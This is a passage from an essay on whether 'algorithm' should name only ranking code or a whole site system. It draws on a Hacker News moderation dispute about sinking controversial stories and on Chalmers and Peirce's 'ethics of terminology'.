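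This is good advice for legislators, who might otherwise exempt a harmful spreadsheet because it seems too simple to be an algorithm. Following it would also have shortened the Hacker News thread, since dang accepted early on that controversial stories sank. But although the figures for the two imaginary sites describe their impact completely, they don't show what to repair. They also don't show whether the site should have kept those 60 stories up, which is what dang and Garrett disagreed about.

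People could at least choose words that make it easier to name a faulty part. Chalmers accepts that they can sensibly debate what a word ought to mean, a subject the philosopher Charles Peirce called "the ethics of terminology". A word's accepted meaning affects which ideas stand out, which questions are easy to raise and which conclusions people draw, so the user who wanted to keep "algorithm" for the code had a point. If "system" means the whole site, a critic can call the system unfair and still ask whether the algorithm, the flaggers or the moderators should change.
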